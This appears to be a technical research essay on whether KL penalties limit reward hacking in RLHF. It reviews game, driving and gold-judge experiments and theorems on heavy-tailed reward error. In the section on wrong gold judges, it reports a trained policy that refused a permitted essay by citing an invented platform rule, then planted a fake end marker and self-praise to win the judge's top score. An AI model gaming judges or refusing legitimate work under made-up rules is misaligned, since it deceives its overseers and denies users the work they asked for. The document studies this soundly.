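A human with 13 games came second. The two Diplodocus agents had higher average scores than everyone else who played more than two games, but the margins of error are too wide to show that they were better than the best human players. A contractor ended many of the first 80 or so games earlier than the rules specified.

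The most informative comparison is BRBot, which trained to score as highly as possible against players who imitate people, with no penalty on its own play. It still beat DORA by 10 points, about twice the standard error of the difference, and finished only 4 points behind Diplodocus-High, a gap well within the noise. So the tournament is good evidence that an agent needs a realistic model of the people it plays with, but much weaker evidence that it needs a penalty on its own behavior.

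The difference between the two approaches was clearer in games among AI agents, where the two Diplodocus agents averaged 28% and 29% and BRBot averaged 18%. However, five of the eight other agents in that pool used the same kind of search as Diplodocus, which may have favored it.

Three expert players also reviewed games without knowing which agent was which. Each picked a Diplodocus agent as the strongest and as the one they would most like to cooperate with. They disagreed about the details, with one calling Diplodocus-Low "exceptional" and another calling it "very weak". One expert noticed that DORA, playing Turkey, kept making moves that only made sense if Russia didn't attack.

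### An exact and bounded score

Diplomacy has no reward model, because the rules determine the final score and that score is what the players are trying to maximize. Error still arises because self-play estimates how well an action will do against copies of the agent, while the action's real value depends on how people respond. If U is the self-play estimate and V is the real value, the error X = U − V can be no larger than 1, because both scores lie between 0 and 1. A bizarre set of orders therefore can't mistakenly earn a thousand times the normal reward, the way the adversarial sentence in LawrenceC's example could.

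The reference policy was also unusually good, because tens of thousands of human games cover most of the situations that come up, and the people in the tournament were playing the same game as the people in the data. The Diplodocus results therefore support the KL penalty for making agents compatible with people. They don't show whether the penalty can limit the effects of large reward errors, or whether it works when the reference policy is poor.

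### Driving among human drivers

Driving has the same coordination problem, but with a less complete reward. In *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024) trained simulated cars through self-play and rewarded them only for reaching a destination. The reference policy imitated 30 minutes of human driving.

In tests on 10,000 new traffic scenes, the penalty reduced collisions from 8.9% to 6.4% when one trained policy drove every car, and from 27.3% to 14.7% when a single trained car drove among replays of recorded human traffic. We would expect a larger improvement with human traffic if the penalty helped the policy learn human conventions. However, the share of cars leaving the road rose from 7.0% to 9.3%.

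*SPACeR* (2025) used a much larger model of human driving as the reference policy. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues point out that SPACeR's training also replayed recorded pedestrians and cyclists, which makes the effect of the penalty hard to isolate. In their own experiment, the trained policy controlled every road user during about 63 years of simulated driving. They rewarded reaching the destination and penalized crashing or leaving the road, but gave no reward for following distance, yielding or a normal speed.

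Among replayed human traffic, the car caused a collision in 2.1% of scenes when trained without the penalty and in 0.7% when trained with a penalty toward a reference policy based on 30 minutes of driving. The largest change in speed in a crash fell from 14.8 to 7.4 meters per second. Cars trained with the penalty also took longer to finish a scene, averaging 6.4 seconds instead of 3.8. But they left the road more often, in 1.4% of scenes instead of 0.6%, so the share of trips without any incident hardly changed (96.8% against 96.7%).

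The reference policy didn't have to drive well. The one based on 30 minutes of data completed only 37% of trips safely by itself, so self-play corrected most of its faults. Its quality still mattered up to a point. A reference policy based on only 10 minutes of data led to more total collisions than using no penalty, while one based on 30 hours reduced at-fault collisions no further than the 30-minute one did.

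Both papers by Cornelisse and her co-authors use forward KL instead of the reverse KL used in RLHF and Diplomacy. Forward KL suits the goal of learning conventions, but it barely penalizes an occasional bizarre maneuver, so the driving results are weak evidence about whether KL penalties catch rare reward hacks.

The replayed drivers also can't react to the car, and some cut into its lane without leaving it room to avoid a crash. In the 200 scenes with the most crossing traffic, the best-trained cars with the penalty caused collisions 2.1% to 3.0% of the time, depending on the reference policy, compared with 4.9% without it. It is not yet known whether the improvement carries over to real roads.

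## Experiments that score the policy with a second judge

During RLHF training, developers see only the proxy reward, which tends to rise whether or not the answers are getting better. Checking true utility would take new human ratings at every stage, which is expensive. Some researchers therefore replace the human raters with a second, larger model. They optimize a policy against a small reward model and track how the larger model scores the policy's answers.

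### A gold model in place of people

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) set the pattern for these experiments in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They treated the score of a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model as true utility. This model came from InstructGPT, OpenAI's project to train GPT-3 to follow instructions. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the answer with the higher gold score as better. They then trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these comparisons.

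They then optimized a policy against each proxy, using either best-of-N sampling or reinforcement learning. The starting policy, usually a 1.2-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 trained on human demonstrations, served as the reference policy. They did not optimize against the gold model, so they could see when its scores diverged from the proxy's. They shifted all scores so that the reference policy averaged zero, and scaled the gold scores to a standard deviation of 1.

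One of their test questions was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a 12-million-parameter proxy, the best of 10 answers was "A sponge", which had a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a sentence about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. But the gold score for a single question doesn't always fall with more optimization. The best of 30,000 answers was about a pothole, and its gold score was slightly higher than the sponge's. The pattern is only clear in averages over many questions.

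### Where the gold score peaks

On average, the gold score first rises and then falls as the policy moves away from the reference policy, while the proxy score keeps rising. Gao and colleagues fitted a curve for each method, with d as the square root of the KL divergence:

Best-of-N: gold score = d·(a − b·d)

Reinforcement learning: gold score = d·(a − b·ln d)

The constants a and b depend on the proxy. Roughly, a sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and b sets how fast the gains fade. The researchers chose these formulas to fit the data rather than deriving them from theory. But they chose the best-of-N formula using results only up to N = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it then correctly predicted the results up to N = 60,000 (about 10 nats). The formula for reinforcement learning has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it probably fails very close to the reference policy.

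For best-of-N, the slope of the curve is a − 2b·d, so the gold score peaks at d = a/(2b). With invented values of a = 1 and b = 0.25, it peaks at 1 when d = 2, which is a KL divergence of 4 nats, or about the best of 147 answers. At 9 nats, or about the best of 22,000, it falls to 0.75. For reinforcement learning, the slope is zero when ln d = a/b − 1. With a = 0.6 and b = 0.2, the peak is at d = 7.4, or about 55 nats, and at about 400 nats the policy scores no better than the reference policy.

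Larger proxies had a smaller b, so the gold score peaked at a higher KL and reached a higher value. More training data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies predicted the gold model's choices little better than chance. A 6-billion-parameter policy started with better answers than the 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from optimization, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL.

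Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on, though heavy-tailed errors or a reference model that only approximates the trusted policy could also contribute. The pattern also appears in *direct alignment* methods, which train a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula fits these methods too, with GPT-4's preferences as the gold standard.

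### Adding a KL penalty

Gao and colleagues ran all of the reinforcement learning experiments above without a KL penalty. They varied the penalty's strength in separate runs, where the policy and the proxy each had 1.2 billion parameters. At a given KL divergence, the penalty raised the proxy score without measurably improving the gold score, so it widened the gap between them.

The KL penalty mainly made the KL divergence level off sooner, and the gold score leveled off with it. Training without the penalty and stopping at the same divergence gave about the same gold score. Gao and colleagues concluded that the penalty's effect on the gold score was "akin to early stopping".

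They were less sure of this result than of their others. It rests on overlapping curves in a plot, and they had seen signs that it could be particularly sensitive to training settings, which they mostly left at default values. Their reinforcement learning algorithm, PPO, also discourages large steps away from a *recent* version of the policy, which slows the growth in KL even without an explicit penalty. They didn't know why this seemed to cause less overoptimization than the explicit penalty did.

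In an idealized form of training, the penalty and early stopping are exactly equivalent. Suppose each training step multiplies every answer's probability by exp(ηU), where η is the step size, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. After t steps, the policy is proportional to π₀·exp(ηtU), which is the best policy under a KL penalty with β = 1/(ηt). With η = 0.1, stopping after 5 steps gives the policy for β = 2, and stopping after 20 steps gives the policy for β = 0.5.

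In the first section's example of an ordinary answer, a good answer and a hack, these are the policies with average true utilities of 1.43 and 0.19. Changing β only moves the policy along a single path from the reference policy toward the hack, and the best point on that path is near β = 2.2.

### A repeat with modern judges

The models in Gao and colleagues' experiments are now very old. In March 2026, Liu, Yu and colleagues used the same design with newer models in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. Their gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model that they prompted to score answers from 0 to 9. They trained smaller judges based on Alibaba's Qwen3 models to predict these scores, using about 164,000 examples, and then trained policies against the smaller judges.

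Nearly all of the policies trained against judges that score answers directly, without reasoning first, eventually got close to the maximum score of 9 from their own judge. Their gold scores rose at first and then fell sharply. With larger judges, gold scores peaked higher and fell later, but even the 14-billion-parameter judge didn't prevent the decline. That judge's agreement with the gold judge on existing answers was 88, where 100 is perfect.

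Liu and colleagues then tested whether a KL penalty would help by training Meta's Llama-3.1-8B against the 14-billion-parameter judge with penalty weights of 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. The policy hacked the judge in a similar way at every weight, and they concluded that the penalty could not prevent it. They published the scores only as curves, without numerical values, so the results show a shared rise and fall but not a measured difference between the peaks. The test covered only one policy and one judge.

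Even the largest weight, 0.1, may have been a fairly weak penalty. The training algorithm, GRPO, generates a group of eight answers to each prompt and divides the differences in their scores by the group's standard deviation. Scoring one standard deviation above the group's average therefore offsets roughly 10 nats of divergence at a weight of 0.1, and roughly 1,000 at 0.001. Once nearly all answers score close to 9, the division also magnifies the small differences between them, so the penalty doesn't become relatively stronger as the scores approach the maximum. A weight well above 0.1 might have stopped the policy before the decline.

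### When the gold judge is wrong

The gold-judge design depends on the gold score being a good stand-in for true utility. Gao and colleagues acknowledged that their setup leaves out any mismatch between the gold model's labels and what people want. They also warned that their curves might no longer hold once policies can deliberately manipulate the judge.

Liu and colleagues found manipulation of this kind when they trained policies against judges that write out their reasoning before giving a score. These policies got very high gold scores, which at first looked like a solution to reward hacking. But when asked for a 350-word essay on personal habits, one policy refused, citing a platform rule it had made up. It then wrote a fake end-of-answer marker and a note praising the refusal. The gold judge reasoned that the refusal was correct and gave it a 9. The researchers found the same strategy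 throughout the 100 outputs they inspected, even though they had already instructed the judge to give very low scores to answers crafted to win high ones.

The trick also worked on a different judge. On the creative writing part of Arena-Hard, a public benchmark, GPT-4.1 rated this policy's answers above those of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time. Liu and colleagues tested the KL penalty only with non-reasoning judges, so we don't know whether it would have prevented this strategy. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* uses a panel of three frontier models from different families to reduce dependence on any single judge. That should catch mistakes specific to one model, but it won't help if the same trick works on all three.

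### Distance and direction

Both sets of experiments suggest that the KL penalty limits how far a policy moves but does little to change its direction. KL divergence doesn't depend on the reward. Gao and colleagues point out that a policy can change in ways that add KL but affect neither score, while a small, well-targeted change can alter its behavior substantially while adding little KL. In their experiments, reinforcement learning also used far more KL than best-of-N for a similar gain, so the same number of nats can mean very different amounts of optimization. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) similarly argues that maximizing a flawed proxy within a smaller KL limit is "still a constrained optimization against a misspecified objective".

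The best policy under a KL penalty keeps the reference model's relative odds between answers with the same score, as in the comparison with best-of-N. So if a checker accepts some wrong answers, those answers make up the same proportion of the accepted answers at every β.

Real training can change the proportion of accepted answers that are wrong. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) showed this with a tiny network that multiplies single digits. The network was trained without a KL penalty, using a checker that accepted the right answer and one chosen wrong answer to each of 64 problems. Before training, about 13% of accepted answers were wrong. When each wrong answer was accepted on only one problem, this fell to 2.5%. When the checker accepted the same wrong answer on every problem, the proportion ended at 16%, which is within the margin of error of no change, but at three times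 the learning rate it rose by about 60 percentage points. Whether training favored right or wrong answers depended on how the problems shared the network's parameters and on the step size, neither of which a KL penalty directly controls.

The strongest evidence for the penalty is in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026). They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on grade-school math problems with another language model as the judge. The trained model solved 55.5% of the test problems with the penalty and 1.9% without it. This doesn't contradict the comparison with early stopping. In a similar run with a smaller model, accuracy without the penalty peaked early and then collapsed, and a penalty that keeps the policy from reaching the collapse will look very good compared with a run that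 continues through it.

However, Ackermann and colleagues also compared policies on general instructions and used early stopping in every run. The KL penalty still raised the share of answers the judge preferred to a reference answer by 4 to 9 percentage points, depending on model size. This result is harder to reconcile with the claim that the penalty only acts as early stopping, and it supports Gao and colleagues' warning that their own finding might depend on training settings.

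In a summarization task with a gold reward model, Ackermann and colleagues kept the KL penalty but periodically replaced the reference policy with the current policy. In the idealized theory, i rounds at penalty β give the same policy as one round at β/i, so resetting should be no better than weakening the penalty. In practice, for a 1-billion-parameter model, resetting gave higher gold scores at a given KL than any fixed penalty they tried. The model's win rate against reference summaries, judged by the gold model, rose from 62% to 78%. For one of the other three models, resetting made almost no difference.

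Their explanation is that reward hacks often sit on sharp peaks of the proxy reward, where a small change in the policy changes the score a lot. Long training between resets tends to settle in flatter regions, where the proxy was more accurate. They then penalized sharpness directly and dropped the KL penalty, which raised accuracy on the math problems from 55.5% to 67.8%. The proxy can still be wrong in a flat region, though, and they acknowledge that their method could make hacking worse in that case.

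Developers can also correct the proxy during training by collecting new labels on the current policy's answers. By Gao and colleagues' formula, retraining the proxy once, halfway to the original peak, would raise the gold score at the original peak's distance by 69%. This assumes that the new proxy is as good around the new policy as the old one was around the reference policy, which they didn't test.

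### What a tight budget costs

A defender of the KL penalty can accept all of this and still argue that direction doesn't matter if the policy stops early enough. In Gao and colleagues' curves, the gold score rises before it falls, so a tight enough KL budget stops the policy before the decline. If the policy stops before the peak, it misses the remaining improvement in gold score.

The fitted formulas give an estimate of that loss. If the KL budget allows a fraction f of the distance d at which the gain peaks, the policy gets f·(2 − f) of the maximum gain with best-of-N and f·(1 − ln f) with reinforcement learning, whatever the values of a and b. Since d is the square root of KL, a budget of one quarter of the KL at the peak gives f = 1/2.

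| KL budget, compared with KL at the peak | Share of maximum gain, best-of-N | Share of maximum gain, reinforcement learning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One tenth | 53% | 68% |
| One quarter | 75% | 85% |
| Half | 91% | 95% |
| Equal | 100% | 100% |
| Twice | 83% | 92% |
| Four times | 0% | 61% |
| Nine times | −300% | −30% |

A budget four times too small loses 15% to 25% of the possible gain, while one four times too large loses 39% to 100%, so it makes sense to err on the side of a small budget. The figures for very small reinforcement learning budgets are probably too optimistic, because the formula rises too steeply near zero.

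Finding the peak is harder. Developers without a gold judge would need new human ratings to locate it, and its location depends on the proxy, the amount of data and the training method. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) plots gold ratings against KL for reward models of five sizes, but cautions that the plots are not "a validated quantitative KL budget".

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, offer a partial rule based on how much preference data the proxy learned from. In their model, true rewards are independent and follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. They prove that

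gain in true reward ≤ σ·√(2·min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

where K is the KL budget in nats, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The limit from K is the light-tail guarantee again. The limit from M exists because M comparisons can include at most 2M different answers, and the data carry no information about the rest. Once K exceeds ln(1 + 2pM), a larger budget can't raise this upper limit.

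If p is 1%, 100,000 comparisons justify a budget of about 7.6 nats, and a million justify about 9.9. Cutting the budget from 7.6 nats to 1.9 would halve the largest possible gain. Nobody knows p for a real task, so the rule is more useful for deciding how much to raise the budget when comparisons are added than for setting the initial budget.

Aouad and colleagues tested the predicted effect of data with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The peak gold score grew roughly as the square root of ln M, as predicted. They selected or reweighted answers from the reference policy instead of training a new policy, so they didn't test whether the rule holds for reinforcement learning, which can use KL much less efficiently.

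Even a KL budget set exactly at the peak protects only average quality. A test on 1,000 prompts, the number Liu and colleagues used, would almost certainly miss a one-in-a-million disaster.

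## The proof that a small KL budget fails when errors are heavy-tailed

A small enough KL budget would have prevented the decline in Gao and colleagues' experiments, but Kwa and colleagues prove that this is not true in general. If the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy and true utility is light-tailed, then for any KL budget above zero, there are policies within the budget that have an enormous average proxy reward but no more true utility than the reference policy.

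### A higher average for almost no divergence

Theorem 1 is only about the distribution of rewards, not the answers that earn them. Suppose rewards under the reference policy are heavy-tailed with a finite average. Then for any M and any ε > 0, there is another distribution of rewards with an average above M and a KL divergence from the original below ε.

To construct it, let p(t) be the probability that the reference policy's reward exceeds t. Pick a number c and a threshold t larger than c. Raise the total probability of rewards above t from p(t) to c/t, keeping their relative proportions, and scale down the probability of all other rewards to make room. The average reward then rises by

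(c/t − p(t)) · (average reward above t − average reward at or below t)

Adding a constant to every reward doesn't affect the argument, so we can assume the original average is zero. Rewards above t average more than t, and the rest average less than zero, so the second bracket is greater than t. Once t is large enough for c/t to exceed p(t), the average rises by more than c − t·p(t). Because the original average is finite, t·p(t) goes to zero as t grows, so the average rises by at least about c, and c can be any number.

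The density ratio takes one value above t and another below it, so the KL divergence has only two terms:

KL = (1 − c/t)·ln( (1 − c/t) / (1 − p(t)) ) + (c/t)·ln( (c/t) / p(t) )

The first term goes to zero as t grows, since both probabilities inside its logarithm approach 1. The second term is at most (c/t)·ln(1/p(t)), because c/t is less than 1. By the definition of a heavy tail, p(t) eventually exceeds e^(−at) for every positive a. Then ln(1/p(t)) is less than a·t, so the second term is less than a·c. Since a can be as small as we like, the KL divergence goes to zero.

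With light tails, the KL divergence of the same construction doesn't fall as t grows. If p(t) is e^(−t), the second term approaches c nats. For a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, ln(1/p(t)) is about t²/2, so the term grows roughly as c·t/2.

### An example with a power law

Take the power law from the first section, where the probability of exceeding x is 1/x³ for x above 1. Its average is 1.5 and its variance is 0.75. With c = 10, the construction gives these results:

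| Threshold t | Reference probability of exceeding t | New probability | Rise in average reward | Density ratio above t | KL in nats |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 10⁻⁶ | 10% | 14.9 | 10⁵ | 1.06 |
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁹ | 1% | 15.0 | 10⁷ | 0.15 |
| 10,000 | 10⁻¹² | 0.1% | 15.0 | 10⁹ | 0.02 |
| 1,000,000 | 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.001% | 15.0 | 10¹³ | 0.0003 |

The average rises by about 15 instead of 10 because rewards above t average 1.5t. Raising the average of a normal distribution with the same variance by 15 requires a KL divergence of 15²/(2 × 0.75), or 150 nats. This is about 1,000 times the KL divergence in the second row and 500,000 times the KL divergence in the last row.

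Going down the table, the extreme rewards become much likelier relative to the reference policy, but the divergence shrinks. From the second row to the last, the logarithm of the density ratio less than doubles, while the new policy earns those rewards 1,000 times less often. (A cap on the density ratio itself would rule these policies out.)

The average reward can also grow without limit while the KL divergence shrinks. Kwa and colleagues illustrate this with another power-law distribution, giving the extreme rewards a probability of 1/t^0.8 instead of c/t. In our example, with t at 10¹⁵, this probability raises the average by 1,500 with a KL divergence of less than a ten-billionth of a nat.

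The proof doesn't require a power-law tail. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li et al., 2026) classifies tails by an exponent θ, where the probability of exceeding t falls roughly as exp(−t^θ). A bell curve has θ = 2, an exponential tail has θ = 1, and anything below 1 is heavy. At θ = 0.5, with c = 10 and t at one million, the construction uses 0.0099 nats of KL, which is 34 times as much as with the power law but still goes to zero as t grows.

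### Why a stronger penalty doesn't help

For any heavy-tailed reward, as for the power law in the first section, the tilt formula gives no best policy, whatever β is. Theorem 1 explains this in terms of the penalized objective. With β at 1,000, a very strong penalty for rewards that average 1.5, the policy in the last row of the table still gains 15 points of reward and loses only 0.29 to the penalty. With c at 10,000 and t at 10¹⁰, the gain is 15,000 and the penalty is 0.05. For any policy, another one scores higher. Raising β only means that the better policy has to use rarer and more extreme rewards. A hard budget doesn't give a best policy either, because the average reward within it has no upper limit.

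### From rewards to written answers

Theorem 3 extends the result to language models, which write an answer one token (a word or word fragment) at a time rather than choosing a reward directly. It assumes that choosing a token simply adds it to the text so far and that the reward depends only on the finished text, as in ordinary RLHF.

The proof applies the construction to whole texts. It raises the probability of every text that scores above t by one factor and lowers the probability of every other text by another. Texts with equal rewards keep their relative odds, so the KL divergence between the old and new distributions of texts equals the divergence between the old and new distributions of rewards.

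The remaining step is to find a policy that generates texts with these new probabilities. The policy picks each token with the probability that it comes next among the reweighted texts that begin the same way. Multiplying these probabilities along a text gives the text's new probability. The divergence for a whole text is the sum of the divergences at its tokens, so counting it per token can't make it larger.

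The resulting model behaves almost exactly like the reference model. In the table's last row, it produces an extreme answer once in 100,000 tries. Someone who reads 1,000 of its answers has a 99% chance of seeing no extreme ones.

### What happens to true utility

Theorems 1 and 3 hold however error and true utility V are related, but they leave open what happens to V. Theorem 2 shows that if V is light-tailed under the reference policy, a limit on KL divergence also limits the average V, and any gain in V goes to zero as the divergence does.

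This follows from the inequality behind the light-tail guarantee, with V in place of U. The policy's average V is at most β·KL + β·ln Z for every β, where Z is now the reference policy's average of exp(V/β). Light tails make Z finite once β is large enough. As the divergence shrinks, we can let β grow slowly enough that β·KL still goes to zero. As β grows, β·ln Z approaches the reference policy's average V, so the upper bound does too.

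Combining the theorems gives the main result. When errors make the proxy heavy-tailed but true utility is light-tailed, the average proxy reward can go to infinity while the average true utility returns to the reference policy's level. If V is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, Mroueh's inequality limits how far average true utility can move from that level in either direction. The limit is 0.55σ at the 0.15 nats in the table's second row and 0.024σ at the 0.0003 nats in the last row.

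### What "catastrophic" means

In this theorem, catastrophic Goodhart means failing to improve on the reference policy. The name caused an argument when an early version of the work appeared as a forum post, *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* (Thomas and Kwa, 2023). A commenter objected that doing as badly as if you hadn't optimized at all isn't very bad, since "it's where we started from", and worried that an AI company might take the result as proof that optimization does no harm.

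Thomas and Kwa replied that they meant to echo "catastrophic forgetting", the machine learning term for a network completely losing one skill while learning another. They also argued that the starting point may be bad. If training adds no true utility, the model is no better aligned than it was after pretraining, which is a poor result for a company relying on later training to make the model safe.

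El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, name this distinction more clearly. They call Goodhart's law weak when too much optimization is useless for the true goal, and strong when it is harmful. The low-divergence policies in the theorem are an example of the weak kind.

For a tiny KL divergence to allow arbitrarily large harm, true utility must also have a heavy *lower* tail. This is an inference from Theorem 1, not a result in the paper. Applying the theorem to the loss, −V, shows that if losses are heavy-tailed under the reference policy, some policies have an arbitrarily large average loss at an arbitrarily small divergence. If the loss exceeds x with probability 1/x³, the table applies with the sign reversed, and a divergence of 0.0003 nats is enough to lower average true utility by 15.

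Such a policy exists whatever its proxy reward, but training favors it only if the proxy overrates the disasters. Suppose an outcome with true utility −x always comes with an error of 2x, so its proxy reward is x. Then the policy that raises average proxy reward by 15 lowers average true utility by 15. But if the lower tail of V is light, Theorem 2 applied to −V rules out a large drop in average true utility when the KL divergence is small.

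### When the penalty does work

Theorem 4 gives a favorable result for the case where error and true utility are light-tailed and independent (knowing an answer's true utility doesn't help predict its error). If true utility has no upper limit, the best policy's average V grows without limit as β goes to zero.

We can see why by splitting the tilt into exp(V/β)·exp(X/β). When V and X are independent, the error's factor has the same average at every level of V, so it cancels when the probabilities are normalized. True utility therefore has the same distribution as if developers had trained on V itself with the same β. Some of the KL divergence still comes from shifting the error. If V and X are normally distributed with standard deviations of 2 and 1, the policy with the highest average proxy score at 2 nats raises the proxy by 4.5 and true utility by 3.6.

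Kwa and colleagues state Theorem 4 for light tails in general, but taking β to zero requires tails that fall faster than any exponential. For example, if the error's tail is e^(−x), Z is infinite at β = 1, and no best policy exists for β ≤ 1.

### Keeping only the highest scores

The problem extends beyond KL penalties. Theorems 5 and 6 cover a policy that samples answers from the reference policy and keeps only those with a proxy reward of at least t. This is close to best-of-N sampling, and its KL divergence is much higher than that of the policies in the table. With the power law above and t = 1,000, it is 20.7 nats.

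Both theorems assume that the error X and the utility V are independent. Theorem 5 also assumes that X is *subexponential*, which is slightly stronger than heavy-tailed and means that when the sum of two independent draws is very large, one huge draw is almost always responsible. The tail of V must also be lighter than that of X by more than a factor of t, meaning that t^q·P(V > t)/P(X > t) goes to zero for some q above 1. Then, as t grows, the average V of the surviving answers approaches the reference policy's average.

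In Theorem 6, the error's tail falls so fast that P(X > t + 1)/P(X > t) goes to zero, as it does for a bell curve. If V has a finite average and no upper limit, the average V of the surviving answers goes to infinity, whether V's tail is heavy or light.

An answer with V = 5 needs 5 points less error to reach the threshold t than one with V = 0. If the error follows the 1/x³ power law and t is 1,000, the first answer is only 1.5% more likely to pass. If the error follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and t is just 10, the first answer is about 4 × 10¹⁶ times more likely to pass. So when errors are heavy-tailed, selecting answers that pass a high threshold barely favors good answers over ordinary ones.

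The proof of Theorem 5 makes this argument by splitting V into four ranges. Extremely low values are rare to begin with. Over moderate values, the error's tail is so flat that selection hardly changes V's distribution. Cases where V and X both contribute a lot are rare, because the sum is much more likely to reach t through one huge error. Values of V near or above t are even rarer, because V has the lighter tail.

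Kwa and colleagues checked both theorems with simulated best-of-N sampling, for N from 1 to 65,536. They gave true utility twice the standard deviation of the error, except when the error followed a Lévy distribution, which has infinite variance. With a bell-curve error, average true utility rose steadily with N. In five of the six combinations with a moderately heavy-tailed error, it rose until N was around 100 or 1,000 and then declined, and in the sixth it peaked much later. With the Lévy error, it never rose much above its starting level. So when the error is heavy-tailed, mild optimization can still help, but further optimization can undo the gain.

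### When error depends on true utility

Independence is a strong assumption. One reader of the 2023 post gave the example of smiles on human-looking faces, which normally indicate that people are happy but wouldn't in a world with far more lifelike replicas than people. Thomas and Kwa also expected independence to fail in practice, partly because complicated plans tend to have larger effects and are harder to evaluate.

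Selecting for high scores can fail to keep raising true utility V even when the error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of V. Kwa and colleagues give an example in a footnote. V follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the error follows one with standard deviation 2 when V is between −1 and 1 but is exactly zero otherwise. If the error had that spread everywhere, independently of V, answers with a score U above t would have an average V of about t/5, which grows without limit as t rises. In the footnote's example, nearly all the answers with very high scores are mediocre ones with a large error.

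The footnote gives the limiting average of V as 0, but direct calculation gives 1 because, within the mediocre range, answers with a higher V need less error to pass. Either way, true utility stays bounded, even though the only change was to remove the error from the best and worst answers.

The same thing happens with a KL penalty. At β = 0.5, the best policy's average true utility is 0.49, compared with 2 if the error were independent. At β = 0.2, it is 0.77, compared with 5.

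If the error is independent of true utility V, selecting for a high proxy reward U can't lower the average of V. *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart* (2023), the technical appendix to the forum post, gives a short proof. For any fixed error x, requiring U ≥ t means requiring V ≥ t − x, which can only raise the average of V. Since this holds for every x, it also holds overall.

Without independence, selection can lower true utility without limit, even if the error averages zero at every level of V. The appendix constructs such a case, and the following invented example works similarly. Suppose V follows a bell curve with standard deviation 1, and answers with a positive V have no error. When V is −v, the error is e^(v²/4) or −e^(v²/4), with equal probability. The largest errors then occur only on the worst answers, so practically every answer with a proxy reward above 100 has a true utility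 below −4.3, and practically every answer with one above one million has a true utility below −7.4.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, work out what dependence does in two families of distributions. When V and X are jointly Gaussian, meaning that every weighted sum of them follows a bell curve, and both average zero, the average V of answers with U above a high threshold t is about

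t · (Var(V) + Cov(V, X)) / (Var(V) + Var(X) + 2·Cov(V, X))

They assume that V has a larger variance than X, which makes the fraction always positive, so true utility keeps growing with t. Light tails alone don't make hard optimization safe, because the fraction can be negative if the error has the larger variance. For example, with variances of 1 for V and 4 for X, and a correlation of −0.75, each extra point of proxy reward lowers true utility by a quarter of a point.

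In the other example, true utility follows an exponential distribution with an average of 1 and a minimum of 0. The error follows a power law, and its largest values tend to occur where true utility is lowest, so selecting for a high proxy reward drives true utility toward its minimum. Unexpectedly, true utility falls faster when the error tail is lighter, because in this family of examples a lighter tail comes with a tighter link between large errors and low true utility. Answers with a proxy reward above 100 have an average true utility of about 0.0001 with an error tail of 1/x², and about 0.000001 with 1/x³.

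Dependence between the error and the true reward may also explain why gold scores fell under heavy optimization in Gao and colleagues' experiments, even though Kwa and colleagues found that open reward models appear to have light tails. Kwa and colleagues think the answers with the largest errors may have features that people dislike. They also conclude that KL regularization alone can't explain why RLHF has worked as well as it has.

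### When true utility is heavy-tailed too

The main result assumes that true utility V is light-tailed. This is clearly false for some goals, such as a trading program's profits, since financial returns are heavy-tailed. If V and the error X are both heavy-tailed, then by Theorem 1 some policies with a small KL divergence from the reference policy have an enormous average V, and others have an enormous average X. The outcome depends on which answers have the highest proxy reward.

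Thomas and Kwa considered independent true utility V and error X whose probability densities both fall as exp(−√|x|). Among answers with a very high U, nearly all of U comes from V in about half of them and from X in the rest, so half of the gain is real. But if V has half the spread of X, true utility's share of the gain goes to zero as the threshold for U rises. If V has a sufficiently heavier tail than X, Theorem 5 applies with V and X swapped, and all of the gain is real.

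Optimization does less damage when V and X both have power-law tails. If both tails fall off as 1/x³ and V has half the spread of X, then at any high threshold, one in nine extreme answers is extreme because of high true utility. The other eight are hacks, but the average V still keeps growing as the threshold rises.

One reason to expect the error to have the heavier tail is that a bug in a simulator or scoring program can produce a number thousands of times larger than normal, while few real improvements are that large. A reward model that is as capable as the policy and regularly retrained on the policy's new answers might keep its errors smaller than the differences in true utility. But the independence assumption would still be doubtful, and without it, knowing which tail is heavier isn't enough to determine what happens to V.

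### Whether training would find these policies

The theorems prove that bad policies exist near the reference policy, but training may never reach them. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge this, describing the low-divergence policies as only one of many high-reward families. They think it more likely that, with a fixed β, the reward and the KL divergence will both grow without limit. Theorem 2 then no longer limits true utility, which might rise.

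A fixed β also favors frequent hacking over rare hacking. Suppose the highest-scoring answer earns one million points, the reference policy gives it with probability 10⁻¹⁸, and β is 1,000. Giving that answer once in 100,000 tries adds about 10 points of reward and a penalty of 0.29. Giving it every time adds nearly a million points and a penalty of about 41,000. The best policy therefore hacks almost every time, which developers would notice immediately.

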